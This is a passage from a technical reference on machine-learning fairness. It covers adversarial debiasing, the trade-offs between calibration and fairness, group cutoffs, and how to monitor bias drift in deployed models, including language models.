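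The adversary's inputs determine which fairness criterion the training favours. If the adversary receives only the score, the predictor can fully prevent it from inferring the group only by giving both groups the same distribution of scores, which is demographic parity. If the adversary also receives whether each applicant is qualified, it can already use the difference in base rates, so the predictor only has to remove any further information about the group, which leads to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues proved both results for an adversary that predicts the group as well as possible from its inputs. Their proof that training reaches this point relies on assumptions that they acknowledge neural networks rarely meet.

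A simulation in the same paper shows how demographic parity conflicts with group calibration. The model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a person's group r, coded 0 or 1, and a measurement u that is 1 higher on average in the second group. Ordinary training produced the score sigmoid(0.7u + 0.7r). With an adversary, the score became

sigmoid(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6)

The negative weight on r cancels the group difference in u, so both groups get the same distribution of scores. The simulation's settings imply base rates of 0.50 and 0.76, but both groups now have an average score of about 0.63. On average, the new model overstates the lower-rate group's chances by about 13 points and understates the other's by the same amount.

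Zhang and colleagues then aimed for equalized odds between women and men on Adult, a census data set used to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The last row of the table is calculated from the reported counts.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
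| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| "High income" predictions that were right | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |

The error rates became nearly equal, but the new model correctly identified only two more high-earning women, while identifying 222 fewer high-earning men. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 193 more women. Before debiasing, a "high income" prediction was about equally reliable for both sexes. Afterwards, only half of the women predicted to have high incomes had them, as Chouldechova's identity would suggest, since 11% of the women and 30% of the men had high incomes.

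Adversarial training is also hard to tune. Zhang and colleagues call it "touchy", and their first models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Increasing α gradually during training fixed this.

### Group information that survives the adversary

In work on text, the adversary often takes the model's internal features (the list of numbers that summarizes a text) as input instead of the score. If the features contained no information about the group, no classifier built on them could use group membership.

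In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this with a small neural network trained on tweets. One task was to predict whether an emoji removed from a tweet was positive or negative. The other was to predict whether the tweet mentioned another user. After training, they froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the demographic group of the tweet's author from the network's features. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and learned from the same tweets. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

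| Task and author's attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

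On the sentiment task, the adversary itself was right only 49.0% of the time, so a developer who looked at that number would have concluded that the features no longer revealed race. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. A likely reason is that the adversary had to keep adjusting to a changing network, while the attacker could study a finished one. (The race labels were themselves inferred from location and wording, so these tweets were unusually revealing.)

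Elazar and Goldberg found that making the adversary larger, giving it more weight or using several at once each helped somewhat, but none of these removed all the demographic information. With too much weight on the adversary, the network stopped learning its main task. They advise against relying on adversarial training for fairness.

However, their results do not show that the network's decisions were unfair. A score is a number computed from many features, and it may not use the ones that reveal race. The leak matters most when someone reuses the features, such as by fine-tuning the model for another task. A developer who only needs fair scores should train a new attacker on the scores.

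Later versions changed what the adversary sees or predicts. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) gave the adversary the correct label as well as the model's internal features, following the logic of Zhang and colleagues' method. They measured how far each group's true positive rate was from the overall rate. On tweets, the combined gap was 38.8 points without debiasing, 7.1 with a standard adversary and 4.8 with the new one, which also preserved more accuracy. On biographies, the gaps were 44.5, 38.0 and 36.3. The last two differ by less than the typical variation between runs, so the new adversary's advantage there may be due to chance.

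*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) does not use group labels. Small detectors attached to each layer of a language model predict whether the model will classify a text correctly, without being given the task or its label. If a detector can do this, the model is probably relying on a shortcut. Adversarial training then makes the texts the detectors pick out, and those the model gets wrong, harder to distinguish from the rest. Yin and colleagues report that this often reduces bias at least as much as methods that use group labels. But a shortcut need not involve a demographic group, and they note that the detectors tend to pick out texts with simple sentences.

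Adversarial debiasing can also be applied before a model is adapted to a task. Ernst, Marton and colleagues, in *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, continued the pre-training of BERT while an adversary predicted the gender of the person each sentence described. This took about 18 hours on one graphics card. The model's sentence completions became fairer without losing fluency. When they then trained it to classify occupations, some of the gain in fairness remained, but performance was lower.

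### What recalibration preserves and what it undoes

A single recalibration map for everybody preserves perfect demographic parity. Let S be the score after adversarial training, A the group and f the map. For any range of new scores,

P(f(S) in the range | A) = P(S among the old scores that f sends to the range | A)

If the old scores have the same distribution in both groups, the right-hand side is the same for both, so the left-hand side is too. The argument also works separately for qualified and unqualified people, so a shared map preserves perfect equalized odds. It applies to temperature, Platt, isotonic and beta maps because they all use only the score.

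In practice, adversarial training only approximates these conditions, and a shared map can enlarge the remaining differences between groups. If women average 0.48 and men 0.50, a steep Platt map with a = 5 turns scores of 0.48 and 0.50 into 0.40 and 0.50. A map can also change the effective cutoff. Zhang and colleagues designed their adversary for the Adult data so that it could base its predictions mainly on whether a score was above 0.5. If a Platt map then lowers scores of 0.6 to 0.5, an employer's cutoff of 0.5 is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.6 on the original scores, where the groups' error rates may differ. A shared temperature avoids this problem at a cutoff of 0.5 because it leaves scores of 0.5 unchanged.

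A shared calibration map cannot calibrate scores within each group if adversarial training has achieved demographic parity and the groups' base rates differ. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.3 and 0.5. After adversarial training and a shared map, half of each group scores 0.20 and half scores 0.60, so both groups average 0.40, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

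| Group and score | Share who are qualified | New score with a separate map for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate 0.3, score 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Base rate 0.3, score 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Base rate 0.5, score 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Base rate 0.5, score 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Over the whole pool, the shared scores are perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the people who score 0.20 are qualified, as are 60% of those who score 0.60. Within each group, however, the ECE is 0.10. Separate calibration maps for the two groups remove this error, but by the average-score identity they must also move the groups' average scores from 0.40 back to 0.30 and 0.50. With a cutoff of 0.5, the employer interviews half of each group using the shared scores, but half of the second group and nobody from the first using the separately calibrated scores.

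If the adversary achieved equalized odds instead, one can calculate exactly how the separate maps will differ. By Bayes' rule, in a group with base rate p,

odds of being qualified at score s = p/(1 − p) × P(s | qualified)/P(s | unqualified)

Under equalized odds, the last fraction is the same in both groups, so the correct odds at any given score differ only by the ratio of the groups' base-rate odds. For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, that ratio is 1/0.43, or 2.33, and the two maps differ by a constant 0.85 in logits. An old score that becomes 0.40 in the group with the lower base rate becomes 0.61 in the other. Two applicants with that old score, one from each group, now fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 cutoff, though the debiased model treated them alike.

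An employer who wants both properties can keep two scores, using the debiased one to make decisions and the group-calibrated one to estimate how many of the people selected are qualified. Using a separate temperature for each group is a partial compromise. It doesn't change decisions made at a cutoff of 0.5, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, but this also means it can't lower a score of 0.60 to the correct 0.48.

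Recalibration also has to come after adversarial training, because that training changes the model's weights and therefore its scores. A calibration map fitted beforehand no longer matches the model.

### Training for fairness can damage calibration

Zhang and colleagues reported error rates, Elazar and Goldberg reported leakage, and Han and colleagues reported true positive rates. None of these measures shows how well scores match outcomes after adversarial training. The experiments below measured calibration but used other fairness training methods, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial debiasing.

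In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks on hospital and insurance records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days. They added a penalty for differences in score distributions between patient groups. They compared the distributions across all patients for demographic parity, and among patients with the same outcome for equalized odds. They tested ten strengths of each penalty on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute.

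Without a penalty, the models were usually well calibrated in every group, even when they ranked patients much more accurately in some groups than in others. Stronger penalties for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity generally worsened calibration within groups and, with few exceptions, reduced ranking accuracy for all groups. Penalties for violating demographic parity often had little effect on calibration, but sometimes worsened it just as much.

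Differences in base rates may explain part of this pattern. In one of the databases, 4.5% of women and 5.7% of men were readmitted, so giving both the same average score requires an error of only about half a percentage point in each group. Death rates varied more by age, from 0.6% to 4.0%, and every type of penalty noticeably changed what a given score meant for patients of different ages, as the average-score identity would suggest.

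Pfohl and colleagues also measured whether the same score corresponded to different risks in different groups, an error that only a separate recalibration map for each group can fix. They found this error in some experiments but not others. They did not try to correct the penalized models with any recalibration map.

One experiment on text did include a repair. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments in three ways. Ordinary training minimizes the average error. Reweighting gives more weight to comments from rare combinations of identity and label. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) keeps increasing the weight of whichever combination has the highest error. The first row below gives the ECE for comments that mention no identity, and the other rows give the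 increase over that figure for comments that mention each group.

| Comments | Number | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity mentioned (ECE) | 18,217 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| White people | 276 | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| Black people | 146 | +0.085 | +0.230 | +0.027 |
| Muslims | 247 | +0.061 | +0.092 | −0.014 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | +0.087 | +0.153 | −0.004 |
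| Jewish people | 83 | +0.134 | +0.160 | +0.011 |
| Women | 566 | +0.029 | +0.069 | +0.007 |

Reweighting widened every gap and roughly tripled the gaps for comments about white and Black people. Group DRO nearly closed the gaps, but by making the scores for all other comments about as unreliable. Even this equality may be superficial, because ECE ignores the direction of errors. Two groups can have the same ECE even if the model overstates toxicity in one and understates it in the other.

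The groups contained only 83 to 566 comments, and chance inflates the ECE of small groups. The confidence intervals show signs of this. With ordinary training, the estimate for comments about Black people is +0.085, but its interval runs from +0.077 to +0.180, almost entirely above the estimate. Resampling adds noise, which raises ECE further. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why reweighting tripled some gaps, because all three models were tested on the same comments.

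Temperature scaling changed nothing, since the best temperature was 1.0 for all three models. This is unsurprising for ordinary training, because comments that mention no identity make up about 90% of the data and were already well calibrated, so they largely determined the shared temperature. Surana attributes the failure under Group DRO to a breakdown in the link between confidence and correctness. But that model still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.928, so the problem may instead be that a temperature can only move scores towards or away from 0.5. A shared isotonic map, which Surana did not test, could probably remove most of the overall error, but differences between groups might then reappear.

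Reweighting and Group DRO also scored between 1.5% and 4.3% of the harmless comments about white people, Muslims, or gay and lesbian people above 0.99 for toxicity, while ordinary training scored none of them that high. With either method, a website that automatically deletes only comments scoring above 0.99 would have deleted some harmless ones.

Some researchers train for fairness and calibration together. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues, 2023) avoids the impossibility proofs by choosing a definition of fairness that is compatible with calibration. Under this definition, a model is fair if it predicts each outcome for each group at that group's actual rate. Group calibration guarantees this when predictions are drawn at random according to the scores. The definition only prevents a model from exaggerating existing differences between groups, so someone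 who considers those differences unjust would not accept it.

On seven small tabular data sets, fitting a separate temperature for each of two groups reduced ECE by 0.25% to 2.3%. It improved fairness on four data sets and worsened it on three. Calibration penalties during training had much larger effects. The settings best for fairness reduced unfairness by 82% to 98% but increased ECE by 5% to 107%, while the settings best for ECE made fairness much worse. These results don't contradict the guarantee, because Brahmbhatt and colleagues measured ECE over both groups together. They also used the test sets to pick the best results from many rounds of training, and one test set had fewer than 60 people, so some of the extreme percentages probably reflect luck.

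### Changing the model or changing its decisions

An employer who only wants to equalize error rates can do so by setting a separate cutoff for each group, without retraining the model. Researchers disagree about whether training for fairness gives better results.

*Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) provides evidence for training. The researchers fine-tuned trained models using an adversary that predicts the model's bias on a small batch of cases, rather than each person's group. When the predicted bias exceeds a limit, the method multiplies the model's ordinary training loss by a larger factor. On three tabular data sets and a collection of celebrity photographs, this and similar methods clearly outperformed three post-hoc methods, including the randomized method of Pleiss and colleagues. They note that only their own methods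 could optimize the exact measure used for the comparison, accuracy subject to a limit on bias.

The photograph test also compared the methods on unequal terms. Its model judged whether people looked young, and adversarial fine-tuning raised the model's balanced accuracy from about 0.82 to about 0.91, probably because only the last layers of the original had been trained for this task. The post-hoc methods had to work with the weaker original model's scores.

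Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that mismatched starting models have distorted many such comparisons. Another common mistake is to compare a post-hoc method that makes error rates exactly equal with a training method that tolerates a small gap and therefore gives up less accuracy. Their procedure removes both problems:

1. Train 1,000 models on each data set, some with fairness methods and some without.
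2. "Unprocess" each model by choosing the cutoff for each group that gives the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness.
3. Select the model that is most accurate after this step.
4. For each permitted gap in error rates, find the group cutoffs that give this one model the fewest errors, flipping coins where necessary.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

The second step shows how good a fairness-trained model's scores are once the fairness constraint is removed. Across 11,000 models and six tabular data sets, the most accurate model, with its cutoffs adjusted by group, matched or beat every other model at every permitted gap. On three of the five main data sets, that model came from a fairness method. Training for fairness can therefore still be useful, but in these tests its benefit came from producing better scores, to which group cutoffs could then be applied.

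This result has a theoretical explanation. Hardt and colleagues had proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, adjusting its cutoffs gives nearly the best possible decisions with equal error rates. Gradient boosting, the method behind all the winning models, probably produces such scores on large tables with few columns. Cruz and Hardt tested five fairness methods but not adversarial debiasing, and they left text and images to future work.

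Experiments on text seem to favour debiasing during training over post-hoc correction, but they rarely test group cutoffs, the post-hoc method that Cruz and Hardt's claim concerns. Han and colleagues compared adversarial training with INLP, which they classify as post-processing. INLP repeatedly removes from a trained model's features the directions that best predict the group. On tweets, it left a gap of 14.6 points, compared with 4.8 for adversarial training at similar accuracy. But INLP does not set group cutoffs, so this result is little evidence for or against Cruz and Hardt's claim. Atwood and colleagues found that a fairness penalty in training usually beat a later correction, but their correction did not use group cutoffs either.

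Surana tried a separate cutoff for each identity, with poor results. After ordinary training, the error rate for comments about white people was 19.9 points above the rate for comments that mentioned no identity, and the new cutoff reduced this gap only to 19.7. For comments about Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points. Surana attributes this to the many errors that are harmless comments with very high toxicity scores, which no cutoff can separate from truly toxic ones. The small number of comments available for choosing each cutoff may also have contributed. Because the cutoff for other comments stayed fixed, this method could not close a gap by making results worse for those comments, as methods for equalized odds can.

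Training for fairness did not solve this problem either. Surana reports that reweighting and Group DRO left the ranking of comments within each identity group unchanged. They made harmless comments about an identity less likely to score above toxic comments that mentioned no identity, but they also made toxic comments about an identity more likely to score below harmless comments that mentioned none. Lowering all scores for comments about that identity by a fixed amount would have the same two effects without retraining.

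Debiasing during training may still have an advantage for text classifiers that it lacks for tabular models. A text classifier's scores can be far from the best possible predictions, for instance because the model has learned to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity. In that case the theorem doesn't apply, and training could improve the features behind the scores. Researchers could test this by unprocessing adversarially trained text classifiers and comparing them with ordinary ones that use group cutoffs.

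The choice also depends on what information and access an employer has. Group cutoffs require knowing each applicant's group when decisions are made, and they would probably be illegal in American hiring. Adversarial debiasing needs the group only during training, although a model that receives the group as an input may learn to treat the groups differently, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. Adversarial training also requires access to the model's weights and must be repeated for every new version, whereas calculating group cutoffs usually takes seconds once the scores are available.

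## Measuring and preventing bias drift after release

A recalibration map or a set of group cutoffs fits only the population and model that produced the data used to set it. Both can change after release, so a small difference between groups at launch can grow even if the correction stays the same. This change over time is called bias drift. Most tests of monitoring methods use tabular data or simulations. Studies that track language models over time mainly measure political answers, wording or stereotypes rather than confidence calibration.

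### Causes of drift

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change in the data: covariate, prior and concept drift. In a deployed language model, bias can also drift because the system itself changes.

| What changes | Example in hiring | Effect on scores that were calibrated at launch |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of applicants (covariate drift) | The employer starts advertising at another university | Still right if they were right for every kind of applicant |
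| The base rate (prior drift) | A training scheme raises the share of qualified applicants | Too low throughout |
| The relation between application and outcome (concept drift) | Applicants polish their letters with chatbots, so good writing is a weaker sign of skill | Wrong in either direction, often with a worse ranking |
| The system | The provider updates the model, or the employer rewrites the prompt or a filter | Unpredictable until someone tests it |

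Scores that appeared perfectly calibrated can become biased when the mix of applicants changes. In the earlier example, half the group has a true probability of 0.2 and half has 0.6, while the model gives everyone 0.4. If the people with a probability of 0.6 become three quarters of the group, the true average rises to 0.5 and the scores are too low by 0.1 on average. Multicalibrated scores would remain calibrated after this change if the collection of groups separated the two kinds of applicants.

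Concept drift is harder to repair. No formula converts the old scores into the new ones, so the employer needs fresh outcomes. If the applications now contain less information about skill, recalibration cannot restore it. System changes also require new data. Bhatt and Ivanova found that label-prior corrections seldom kept most of their benefit after the model or prompt format changed.

### How a changed base rate makes a correction stale

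A pure change in base rate is the one case with an exact remedy. Suppose a group's base rate rises from 0.3 to 0.45, while qualified people's applications look as they did before, and so do unqualified people's. By Bayes' rule, only the base-rate part of each applicant's odds then changes, so

new odds = old odds × (0.45/0.55) / (0.30/0.70) = old odds × 1.91

A score of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 1.91, so the correct new score is 1.91/2.91, or 0.66. A score of 0.20 should become 0.32, and a score of 0.80 should become 0.88. If the employer keeps the old scores and a cutoff of 0.5, it rejects everyone who scores between 0.34 and 0.50, even though each of them is now more likely than not to be qualified.

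The remedy is to add 0.65 to every logit in the group. A Platt map can do this through its shift b, but temperature scaling cannot. If the other groups' base rates have not changed, the correction must be group-aware so that it shifts only this group's logits.

An auditor may miss the change, depending on the fairness measure. Suppose the employer's cutoff gives this group a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.20.

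| Measure for the group | Base rate 0.30 | Base rate 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share interviewed | 0.35 | 0.425 |
| Interviewed people who are qualified | 60% | 74% |

A check of equalized odds would show no drift, while a check of demographic parity would show the interview rate rising by 7.5 points. A check of group calibration would show that the scores are too low. If qualified people in this group average 0.70 and unqualified people average 0.13, the group's average score rises from 0.30 to 0.39 on its own, but by the average-score identity it should reach 0.45.

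The employer can estimate the new base rate p before any outcomes arrive. The share interviewed equals 0.70p + 0.20(1 − p), so a share of 0.425 implies a base rate of 0.45. This works only if nothing else has changed. If the interview rate rose because applicants had started to use chatbots for their letters, the calculation would overestimate how many of them are qualified.

### Fixed tests, live samples and monitors without outcomes

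A fixed test runs the same inputs through the system at regular intervals, for example 500 applications, each in versions that differ only in the applicant's name. Because the inputs stay the same, a lasting change in the answers suggests that the system, or the way researchers query it, has changed. The test cannot detect a change in who applies, and it can become less useful as developers train on public test questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tracked models' refusals, estimated that weekly tests of three models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in API fees.

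A sample of live traffic shows the combined effect of all the causes of drift on real applicants, but not which cause is responsible. The employer also needs group labels, which many organizations lack, and outcomes, which can take months to arrive. Comparing live traffic with the fixed test narrows down the cause. If a gap widens in live traffic while the fixed test results stay the same, the applicants or the outcomes have probably changed. If the fixed test results change too, the cause is more likely to be the model, prompt or filters.

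Some monitors do without outcomes. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, compare the distributions of scores in two groups. Their measure, quantile demographic disparity (QDD), sorts each group by score, cuts it into the same number of equal bins, and computes for each bin b

QDD(b) = average score of the first group in bin b − average score of the second group in bin b

With ten bins, the measure compares the lowest-scoring tenth of women with the lowest-scoring tenth of men, then the next tenth, and so on. It needs no cutoff and uses the same units as the model's output.

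The demonstration simulates a model that uses tabular data to predict salaries for 20,000 invented job seekers a day. On the second day, a software fault records every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. With a single bin, QDD fell from $156 to −$8,677, and a breakdown by feature pointed to education. A conventional monitor could have missed the fault. The ratio of women's to men's chances of a predicted salary above a threshold was 0.99 at $50,000, 0.85 at $100,000 and 0.66 at $200,000, and only the last of these breaks the 80% rule. The size of the reported drop in QDD is puzzling. A fifth of the job seekers had postgraduate degrees, and the fault lowered the predicted salary of each woman among them by $20,000, so the women's average should have fallen by about $4,000.

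A monitor that doesn't use outcomes cannot distinguish unfair drift from a real change in base rates. In the earlier example, it would detect that the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.39, but not that the new average is still too low. It would also miss a change in the relation between applications and outcomes if the applications looked the same. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend using QDD alongside measures that need outcomes.

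FairCanary can also repair scores automatically by giving each person in the lower-scoring group the score of the person at the same rank in the other group. This enforces demographic parity, so it breaks group calibration whenever base rates differ. In the simulation, fixing the software fault is the better solution.

Text is harder to monitor than tables because it has no fixed columns. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a workaround in Amazon's commercial monitoring service. A language model turns each incoming text into a list of numbers, and the software measures how similar these lists are, on average, to those of the training texts. A fall in similarity suggests that users have changed what they write about or how they write. An average over all users could easily hide such a change in a small group.

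### Separating drift from noise

Measured gaps move even when nothing has changed. If two groups of n people have the same true interview rate p, the measured gap between them has a standard error of

sqrt(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 people per group and a rate of 0.3, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.029. If the true gap is zero, the measured gap will still exceed 0.057 in either direction about one week in 20. An employer that compares 20 pairs of groups every week would see about one such result a week on average. With 50 people per group, the standard error is 0.092.

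*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticizes the common practice of comparing a single number with a fixed limit, because it produces false alarms for small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. The paper proposes using statistical tests that adapt to group size and reporting the smallest disparity they could detect.

Amazon's service uses confidence intervals to account for noise. As AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* explains, the user sets an allowed range for a bias measure, such as −0.1 to 0.1, and a time window, such as two days. The service resamples the data from that window to estimate a confidence interval for the measure, and raises an alarm only if the whole interval lies outside the range. With 95% intervals and 500 people per group, the measured gap would have to exceed roughly 0.16 to raise an alarm. With 50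 per group, the threshold would rise to roughly 0.28, so the service would raise few false alarms for small groups but would often miss real bias in them.

Nigenda and colleagues tested the procedure on the Adult census data, where the true gap between groups was 0.199. They varied the allowed range so that the software should raise an alarm in only some of the tests. With about 200 people, it responded correctly more than 80% of the time when the gap was inside the range or far outside it, and slightly less often in an intermediate case. With about 2,000 people, it was almost always correct.

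Judging each window separately wastes information when a small excess persists. The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, adds up the excesses:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + d_t − k)

Here d_t is the gap in week t and k is the gap the employer tolerates. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it, so good weeks cannot build up credit. An alarm sounds when C_t passes a limit h. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, uses k = 0.11, which is a conventional limit of 0.10 plus a little slack, and h = 0.10. A run of weekly gaps might then look like this:

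| Week | Gap d_t | d_t − k | C_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 (alarm) |

With 500 people per group, none of these weeks would set off an alarm under the interval rule, because no single gap reaches 0.16.

The right k and h depend on group size. By a standard approximation, with these settings and 500 people per group, a true gap of 0.13 would set off an alarm after about six weeks, and a tolerable gap of exactly 0.10 would set off a false alarm about every 84 weeks. With 50 people per group, the same 0.10 gap would set off a false alarm about every six weeks. An employer with small groups therefore has to raise h or use longer windows, both of which delay alarms.

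### Records of language models over time

The clearest record of demographic bias comes from small models. In *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024) tested versions of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained further on new Twitter posts every three months between 2020 and 2022. They measured the percentage of sentence pairs in which each version rated a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite, so a score of 50 means no overall preference.

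On the test set CrowS-Pairs, the overall score hardly moved over time, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 5.8 for skin colour, 5.4 for sexual orientation and 5.3 for religion. This is partly because the scores for skin colour and sexual orientation tended to move in opposite directions, so some changes cancelled out. On a second test set, StereoSet, religious bias rose from 51 to 63 in two years. Even the direction of religious bias differed between the two sets, averaging 43 on CrowS-Pairs and 56 on StereoSet.

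Because all versions share one design and the test sentences stayed the same, the differences must come from training. But there was only one version per quarter, so it is impossible to separate the effect of new posts from random variation between training runs. The confidence intervals don't measure that variation, because they come from resampling the quarterly scores rather than from repeated training.

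The longest records of bias drift in commercial models concern politics. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,000 answers to political questionnaires from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Newer versions appeared less left-leaning, although they still gave progressive personality profiles. The study tested the drift statistically and used dated version names, so a silent update cannot explain the differences. The comparison can't show whether new training data, post-training or something else changed the answers.

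*Changing Tunes* (2026) tracked how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 200 political questions over 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new releases, which suggests that changes to the models caused them rather than chance, though comparing fixed versions would give stronger evidence.

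Even with daily records, it can be hard to tell why a model's answers changed. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. GPT-4o's answers changed abruptly on 2 October, when the name "GPT-4o" began to refer to a newer version of the model. Another abrupt change, on 3 September, affected several Claude and GPT models at once and has no known explanation. Two competitors are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day, so the researchers' own querying software is a possible cause. Answers also varied from day to day in models without internet access, even at temperature zero, which should remove random choice.

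Cen and colleagues also added statements such as "I am Hispanic" to the questions. All the models they analysed changed their answers to some degree, and Gemini models were the most sensitive. These results average over the whole period, so they do not show whether the sensitivity drifted.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) separates chance variation from drift. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to rate 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points, which measures chance variation. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, probably because the order of the questions changed daily. Extending the interval from one day to 25 added only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral's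 chatbot, which changed in the middle of the month.

When Mistral moved the account to a new interface, the chatbot's average stated confidence in its ratings fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, even though the prompt was the same. A recalibration map that an employer had fitted to the earlier confidence ratings would have immediately become outdated. Claude Opus 5 changed only temporarily. On five of the seven days before the release of Opus 5.5, it rated far more actions than usual as having no effect, then returned to normal. A monthly test run on one of those days would have been misleading, so Vasilyev advises checking important judgments on more than one day.

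*GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman et al., May 2026) is the most direct attempt to monitor how current models treat different groups. The audit tested 23 hosted models on fresh news items with prompts such as "I am Y. Tell me how this news article X impacts me", using 42 identities and seven types of question in 12 runs over four batches of news. Answers varied most between identities when the question was about actions or policies that would affect the user, and less when it was about values.

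The audit measures differences in framing, which don't necessarily indicate harm. A new disability benefit, for example, does affect disabled people more. Despite its name, the audit's "semantic" score compares the words in the answers rather than their meaning.

Some models' scores varied much more than others' from batch to batch. The standard deviation was 0.004 for GPT-5.2 and 0.041 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average score was 0.073. But each batch contained different news articles, so these figures reflect the articles and chance as well as any change in the model. The protocol includes a way to remove the effect of chance, which is to query the model several times with the same identity and subtract the variation among those answers from the variation between identities. To isolate drift in the model, the auditors would also have to repeat some old articles in every batch.

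### Trials of correction and monitoring

John tested a correction on tabular lending data for 2015 to 2024, with a simulated recession in 2020 and 2021. He trained a new model each year on data from all earlier years. The default rate rose from about 15% to over 23%. The cutoff that best balanced false positives and false negatives changed from year to year, although the models ranked borrowers about equally well throughout. The gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03 and varied most during the recession.

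"Group recalibration" then reduced the demographic parity gap by 0.026 on average (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.035). The method adjusts each group's decision threshold to bring the groups closer to parity, so it is not group calibration as this reference uses the term. John reports that AUROC stayed the same, but changing thresholds doesn't change the scores and so cannot affect AUROC. The unchanged AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the decisions became less accurate. John also compares the results with uncorrected decisions, which doesn't show whether updating the thresholds every year works better than setting them once.

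Narla's study, published in September 2026, applied group cutoffs, the method of Hardt and colleagues, to eight evaluations based on seven tabular data sets from areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The cutoffs reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was initially above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 0.05. For agricultural loans, one model's gap between types of business rose from 0.009 to 0.031. Applying a correction on a schedule, whether or not a gap has appeared, can therefore introduce bias.

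The five failures among the large gaps were mostly errors of method. Four came from the COMPAS and census data, where the largest gap depended on tiny groups, such as a single Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people turned all four into improvements. The fifth came from choosing cutoffs on the same records used to train the model, a random forest that had practically memorized them. Those cutoffs increased the gap on new records from 0.235 to 0.363, while cutoffs chosen on records the model had not seen reduced it to 0.007. Refitting a correction after release also requires held-out data.

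A fairness ratio can also improve because the model overpredicts an outcome for every group. In one lending test, the model initially predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quartile as for the highest. The cutoffs brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, twice the actual rate. The method had also changed its accuracy target, which may explain part of the overprediction. A monitor should record each group's rate as well as the gap or ratio between them.

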